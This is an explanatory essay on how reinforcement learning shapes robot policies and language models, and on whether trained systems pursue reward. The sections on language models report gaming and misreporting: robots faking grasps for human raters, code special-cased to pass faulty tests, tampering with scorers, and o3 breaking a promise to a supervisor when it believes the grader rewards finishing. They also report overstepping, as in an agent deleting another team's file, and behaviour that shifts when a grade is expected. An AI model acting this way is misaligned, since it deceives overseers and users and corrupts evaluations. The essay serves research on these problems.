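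*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered hand with 20 motorised joints. About 12 times a second, the policy network receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, along with a target, and outputs a small movement for each joint. The network is recurrent, so it has a memory. The researchers trained it entirely in simulation with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the CoinRun policy, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

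No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so Akkaya and colleagues varied theirs during training. They started with one simulated world, based on measurements of the robot. For properties such as friction, the software widened the range of values when the policy did well at the edge of the current range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. This process is an outer loop that selects simulated worlds instead of copying successful learners.

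The network's inputs don't include friction, gravity or the size of the cube. Suppose that half the simulated cubes need a firm grip and half need a light one, and that they look alike. A policy with memory can try one grip and, if that fails, use the other from then on. Over ten moves it succeeds 9.5 times on average, compared with 5 for a policy without memory. Because the policy with memory earns more reward, training favours weights that make the network record how the cube has moved and use the record, although nobody wrote a procedure for working out the physics.

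To check whether the memory held such a record, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial but over 80% accurate within ten seconds. Predictions of the cube's mass stayed at 50–60% accuracy, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

### Results on the real hand

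A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out how to solve the cube, and the network only carried out the moves, one at a time, by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 of these turns and flips. The researchers gave each policy ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average moves completed | Completed half a scramble | Completed a full scramble |
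|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ranges widened automatically, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ranges widened automatically, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate represents two successes in ten trials. The best policy also had far more training than the others, so the table doesn't show how much of its success came from the wider ranges. The comparison is fairer on a simpler task, turning a block to a target orientation, where the policies had equal training. On the real hand, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row, and the one with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3.

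OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that the network was much more likely to fail during the first few moves, when it still had to adapt to the physical hand and cube.

### Erasing the memory and breaking a joint

Akkaya and colleagues tested this adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each, interfering after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. Some of that improvement came from the cube's position, which was random at the start of each trial.

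When the researchers erased the network's memory, the next flip took longer, but later flips sped up again. The network rarely dropped the cube, which was already well placed in the hand. When they changed the physics and left the memory intact, the flips also slowed down and then recovered, but the network failed more often than after the erasure, presumably because its memory led it to make movements that suited the old physics.

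In another test, the researchers stopped a random joint from moving. Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer, but the network never did quite as well as when the joint had been broken from the start. In both cases, it did worse than with an intact hand.

The average times include only trials that completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the most difficult worlds would have dropped out of the average along the way, and it would have improved even if the network had learned nothing.

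The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each condition, but they didn't measure how much worse it did.

### Learning with fixed weights

A two-armed bandit problem is a simpler example of how a network can learn while its weights stay the same. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 of these problems. In each one, the two arms had new, unknown chances of paying out, and the network had 100 pulls. Before each pull, it received its previous choice and the resulting reward. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new problems.

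The frozen network explored the arms, and its memory recorded which ones had been rewarded. Its fixed weights used that record to make choosing the better arm more likely. Learning therefore happens both slowly during training, as an actor-critic algorithm changes the weights, and quickly during each problem, as the network's memory changes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that the network learns to explore because training counts the reward over a whole series of attempts, so it helps to find out early which choices bring reward.

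On new problems, the network did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than the Gittins index, the best possible method for this kind of problem. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

The network could also learn to give up immediate reward for information. In another problem, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the amount showed which arm gave 5. With five pulls, trying the ten arms one by one until finding the best earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, and the other four pulls earn 5 each, for an average total of 20.55. The frozen network used this second strategy.

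Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) obtained similar results in *RL²*. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins method, 438.9 compared with 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins method when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the training, not the network's design. The imitator is a difficult case for definitions of agency because it lacks the history of trial and error that Butlin requires, yet still adapts to new arms with its weights frozen.

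### Which changes the test includes

Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues add that a test can reveal this only if the new effects make a different policy better and the system has some way to respond to them. A frozen network with a memory can respond to some changes but not others.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues had the same odds as the mouse on the ice, except that the better place varied between episodes. Suppose the mouse chooses left, slips to the right and finds cheese. A simple model-free learner would tend to choose left again, because that choice was rewarded. In the equivalent situation, the trained network tended to switch to right, the choice more likely to lead back to the cheese. Neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign of model-based control, although a model-free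 algorithm had trained the network. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern could have other explanations.

The network therefore adapted to the cheese's position, which it could learn only from its rewards. But the ice was the same in every episode. If the ice reversed and the network still relied on the old odds, it would choose right to reach cheese on the right, and would usually fail. It would then count as an agent if we tested it by moving the cheese, but not if we changed the ice, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

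The robot hand's result also depends on the test.

| Change | What the frozen policy does |
|---|---|
| New friction, gravity and cube size, from the ranges used in training | Slows down and fails more often, then recovers |
| A joint stops moving | Recovers partly |
| The designers decide to reward dropping the cube | Keeps holding the cube, because no input tells it about the reward |

The results in the first two rows come from the simulated tests, and the last row follows from the list of inputs. The hand changes its movements when the old ones stop reaching the target, which is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than anything a frozen DQN does. But to predict what the hand will do, it is more useful to know which changes it can handle than to decide whether it is an agent.

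### A policy that follows reward

Turner limited the claim that reward is not the optimisation target to model-free policy-gradient methods. One critic objects that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a policy that optimises reward.

The critic compares two networks trained by the same algorithm to choose which of two arms to pull. One has no inputs and learns to choose the left arm because that arm gives the reward. If the reward moves to the right arm after training, this network keeps choosing left. The other network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and has trained on games in which the reward sometimes moves. After a few pulls without reward, it switches to the right arm, though its weights haven't changed.

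Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by varying the chances of reward during an episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The frozen network revised its choices faster when the chances changed faster, and it did better than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. So the critic is right that model-free training can produce a policy whose choices follow reward after training ends.

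Such a policy is less clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it would have to prefer reward to doing the task. In a bandit problem, getting reward is the task, so a policy can't prefer one to the other. The critic also notes that a simple rule, such as switching after a certain number of failures, could produce the same choices without any model of the game. The objection doesn't apply to the robot hand, because its memory can record how the cube moves but not what earns reward.

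### The target, the reward and the judge

The hand receives its immediate goal as an input that specifies the cube's target orientation and face angles. Someone can change what the hand does next by changing those numbers, without retraining it or editing its weights. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and continued toward the original target, so it was not just carrying out a fixed series of movements.

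The network would solve or scramble a cube depending on the list of targets it was given, so solving the cube was never the network's goal. In the measured trials, the researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube, because this was equally difficult and easier to set up.

The reward influenced how the hand pursued its targets. In training, the hand earned 5 points for reaching a target, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and gained or lost smaller amounts as the cube moved closer to the target or further away. None of the targets included holding on to the cube, so the hand's habit of doing so comes from training.

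In other systems, the reward itself comes from a human judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They fitted a reward function to the answers, using the formula

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

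where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. The policy then trained on the predicted reward. This lets people teach behaviour that they can recognise but can't easily define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such judgements, and did it more elegantly than one trained on a reward function that took the researchers two hours to write.

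The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that 88% of the time, people prefer a clip that looks like a grasp to one that shows a clear miss. Predicted rewards of 2 for the apparent grasp and 0 for the miss fit those judgements. A real grasp and a fake one look the same on camera, so both get 2. If the robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a real grasp and 95% of its attempts at a fake one, its average predicted reward is 1.2 for grasping and 1.9 for faking. More judgements of the same kind wouldn't help, because people would keep making the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

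OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the example doesn't show that the robot represented a judge or intended to deceive one. Training strengthened whatever people approved of, and from that camera angle they approved of the fake grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode among 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. The collection shows that this was not the only such case, but a set of striking cases can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

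### Robots that take instructions

More recent robots adapt to much larger changes than the hand did. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy to control many randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The policy's memory covers several attempts, so it can use what happened in an earlier fall. They tested it in simulation on ten existing robot designs it had not trained on, and scored how far each robot got towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. The policy averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained specially for each robot. A version with only a short memory averaged 0.78, even though it received a description of the robot's body.

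On real robots, the policy switched from rolling to walking when the researchers locked the wheels, and it learned to walk on three legs when they locked a knee. Like the hand, it receives no reward while operating. People direct its movement with numerical commands.

Other recent policies, called vision-language-action models, take their commands in words. OpenVLA, the model in the kitchen experiments, is one example. These models typically learn from human demonstrations, and developers have begun to improve them by reinforcement learning. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that one such method raised a model's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100%, but that most of this work was still limited to simulations or simplified real settings.

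In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), robots attempted tasks such as folding laundry, while people recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes stepped in to correct mistakes. The researchers used these records to train a value function to estimate how many steps remained until success. If the estimate falls from 100 to 80 over ten steps, the robot is ten steps further ahead than predicted. The researchers turned such comparisons into a yes-or-no label for each action and trained the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. To get good behaviour, they then ran the policy with the label set to "yes".

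On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The policy's goals come from the written command, which names the task, from people's verdicts, which define success, and from the label, which directs the policy toward actions that were better than usual. As with AlphaZero, the policy network learns by copying, but the training loop is sensitive to consequences because the labels depend on what earlier actions led to.

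Reinforcement learning can also train a separate policy with a language-instructed model as its guide. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses the larger model's suggestions occasionally, and for only part of training, to produce a policy that can react faster. The policy's goals may then come partly from those suggestions and partly from its own reward.

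*VLRLA* (2026) combines written instructions with the kind of learning the bandit networks did. It adds a module that takes in the robot's past observations, actions and rewards, and the robot improves at a task during use while its parameters stay fixed. Because reward is an input, the critic's objection to Turner applies to this robot, though it didn't apply to the hand. The robot's instruction and reward could also conflict. If someone told it to put a cup on a shelf but rewarded it for putting the cup in the sink, its behaviour would show which had more influence.

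A written instruction doesn't always determine what such a robot does. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, while one trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the task could usually be identified from the image alone. A robot that performs the right task in such a scene may be following the instruction or just doing what it usually does there. To find out which, researchers have to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same, as Srivastava and Aqlan did with OpenVLA.

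## Language models trained for reward

A language model first learns to predict text, and according to Butlin, a model trained only this way isn't an agent. Companies then use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and better at mathematics and programming. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a person, another model that scores answers, or a set of tests run on the model's code. Graders make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model may write a program that gives the right results only for the tests.

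Reward hacking does not require a model to want reward, although the name suggests it does. The boat that circled in a lagoon exploited its scoring rule without any concept of a score. Language models are a harder case, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and they sometimes mention both when reasoning about a task.

### How one score changes a whole answer

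Many recent experiments use the algorithm GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, the grader gives each complete answer a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every word of the answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. An "answer" can include hours of reasoning, commands and file edits, and still get a single score.

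Suppose one of the tests for a programming task is wrong, so no program that follows the task description can pass. In seven of eight attempts, the model writes a program that follows the description and gets a reward of 0. In the eighth, it writes a program that detects the faulty test and returns the output it requires, which gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so $A_i$ is 2.65 for the eighth attempt and −0.38 for each of the others.

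The update also makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning it wrote before the hack, whether that was "the grader only checks this case" or "the customer evidently wants this result".

To detect reward hacks, researchers need a second, better evaluator. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models on 1,461 programming problems, using an evaluator that a program could fool to determine the reward. A stricter evaluator checked the same programs but did not affect the reward. A program that passes the first evaluator but fails the second is a suspected hack, regardless of what the model was trying to do.

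### Four aims that earn the same score

At least four aims could lead a model to satisfy the faulty test. The first is to get reward for its own sake. The second is to pass the check it can see, whether or not the check affects its reward. The third is to complete the task, which the model takes the tests to define. The fourth is to get reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change the model.

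Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that rival theories of what trained models want share the same justification, which is that a model with any of the proposed motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Observers can distinguish these motives only in situations where they would lead to different actions.

| Aim | Only a reviewer's mark now counts towards the score | The customer says to ignore the faulty test, but it still counts | The faulty test still counts, but nothing depends on the score |
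|---|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Works for the reviewer's mark | Passes the test | Passes the test |
| Passing the visible check | Still works to pass the tests | Passes the test | Passes the test |
| Completing the task as understood | Does what the customer seems to want | Leaves the test failing | Does what the customer seems to want |
| Reward as a means | Works for the reviewer's mark | Passes the test | Loses its reason to pass the test |

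These predictions assume that the model knows about the change. The list of aims is also incomplete. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward a plausible aim also make several related aims plausible.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The most direct test so far changes what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that described the grader's preferences as established facts but never showed an AI system acting on them. They chose this over simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise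 a test.

If a model is taught only that graders like a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the second learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's.

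To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user slightly favored the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on. Gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the grader gap probably didn't grow just because later versions were better at absorbing documents.

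Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needed a certain tool to finish, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows the share of trials in which each copy broke its promise.

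| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

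This counts against the idea that the late version only wanted to pass the visible check, since both copies faced the same task. It also counts against the idea that the model was doing what its developers wanted, because each copy tended to do the opposite of what it had learned they wanted. In one published example, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the tests would fail without the tool, and broke its promise. This example counts against a reply that could be made in defense of the second idea, that the model treats the grader as the best authority on what the task really is.

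The method can't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues include both in their definition. Their evidence that models come to want reward more during training is from one training run and mostly short tasks. The document training may also have changed the models in other ways.

### Rewarding the hack

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where cheating was rewarded. Both had learned to alter the tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in the version trained on these tasks. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention the cheats that these models had learned, so the larger gap in gpt-oss-120b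 after training suggests that it had learned something more general than those cheats.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a rule against cheating could stop a model from learning to cheat. They first trained versions of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained these versions, and the original, on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheat could pass. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The versions with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce the cheating.

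On short written tasks with an obvious loophole, however, the versions with the constitution still cheated less than the original. The rule apparently kept some influence on tasks unlike those where cheating had been rewarded. This fits a set of habits tied to particular kinds of task better than a single aim of getting reward everywhere, though a model might also pursue reward only in some kinds of task.

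*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, graded their own answer, and received the grade as their reward. The reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the researchers separated the reward from the self-assigned grade, reward and accuracy remained correlated. Although the self-grading models controlled their reward directly, a model that had only learned to write a high number at the end of every answer would get the same result.

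### Does reward hacking show that reward is the goal?

In a later essay, Turner defends the claim that reward is not the optimization target by distinguishing two kinds of "reward hacking". In reward optimisation, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that happens to score well, such as a program that contains the expected answers. Turner argues that the reward hacking observed in language models is almost entirely specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that was gradually nudged towards altering its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

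Some models write that they want a high reward, but Turner doesn't accept this as proof. The phrase may be a loose way of saying "do well" or an imitation of how people write about AI, or the models may want reward only as a step towards some other goal.

Work on o3 supports his caution about written reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded or monitored, yet successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare. They also couldn't tell from its reasoning why the model misbehaved in tests. In one test, 54.9% of answers included reasoning about grading or monitoring late in this training, compared with 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have acquired better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

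The best reply to Turner is to accept his distinction but dispute his prediction that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily pursue reward. His 2022 argument assumed that a system would acquire its main goals before it learned what reward was. Language models learn this before reinforcement learning starts, so a thought such as "what would the grader want?" can occur early in training and earn reward. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely, partly because he accepts this point and partly because models may imitate the stereotype of an AI that craves reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

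Training on varied tasks might favour models that think about what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical version of this idea. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A trick for one loophole earns reward in 1% of the training, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all of it. The habit has this advantage only if what the model learns about graders in one task carries over to the others.

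In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 came close to being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since it seemed to prefer reward to finishing the task. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in only 9% of trials, although keeping it meant leaving the work unfinished. But a model may value honesty anyway, and the documents had made honesty more prominent. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* provides clearer evidence. It asked models for one kind of number but hinted that another kind would earn reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3 did, sometimes even when told that this would be misaligned.

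Neither result meets the stricter standard in Turner's prediction. To meet it, a model must, after ordinary training, choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across many kinds of situation and also try to influence the reward signal itself. The last requirement may be too strict for judging safety, because a model that lies whenever it believes a grader rewards lying is dangerous even if it never tries to influence the reward signal.

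The toy experiment also prompted a dispute about whether the model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't take such obvious bait, because doing so would expose it. A researcher familiar with the model replied that it had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from taking the bait. He concluded that nobody could yet tell which kind of reward-seeker it was.

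### Habits that ignore the evidence

Some behaviour that reward has strengthened may serve no aim. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same when the evidence changes. For example, a model may keep using a turn of phrase that pleased its graders, even after correctly explaining why the present user dislikes it. A model that pursued the user's approval would stop. A model that pursues reward flexibly might try one way of obtaining an answer key, fail, and work out another.

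By the causal definition of an agent, the turn of phrase resembles the frozen DQN's moves after someone has rewired the joystick.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model in the same test setup. Yet nostalgebraist used the model almost every day and had hardly ever seen it cheat. To explain this apparent contradiction, the post proposes that models can tell when a task looks like it will be graded at the end, and that they pursue reward flexibly mainly in those tasks.

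One commenter objected that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming, and that one person's experience deserves little weight. Nostalgebraist found that plausible but replied that the argument required only that behaviour depend on context. Another commenter suggested that the good behaviour might also come from reward. If some training uses realistic requests and graders with many criteria, a model can't easily guess what will score well, and the simplest way to earn reward may be to help the user.

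If so, we can infer as little about a model's aim from a helpful answer as from a hack. The difference between having reflexes and pursuing a goal may also be a matter of degree, since more varied training would presumably produce reflexes that respond to more of the evidence.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and has tested 20 models. The tracker shows the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The news site InternetUA (2026) also reports some of the results.

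| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures measure behaviour. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The run counts as cheating whether the agent wanted a good score, looked only at the amount of free space, or misunderstood which files it could delete.

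A low rate is just as ambiguous, because a model that wants reward will behave honestly in a test if it believes the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could do well on safety tests and behave differently where it expects no grader.

Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. These instructions both state what the user wants and attach a penalty to cheating, so a model that complies may be following the user's wishes or avoiding a bad grade. Measured rates may also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to find cheating in its own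 tests and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. Whether that is true depends on the model's aim when it cheats. If cheating is a habit tied to one kind of test, it may never appear elsewhere, but a model that acts on its beliefs about graders could cheat on any task where it thinks cheating will score well. To tell these cases apart, developers would need to vary what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same.
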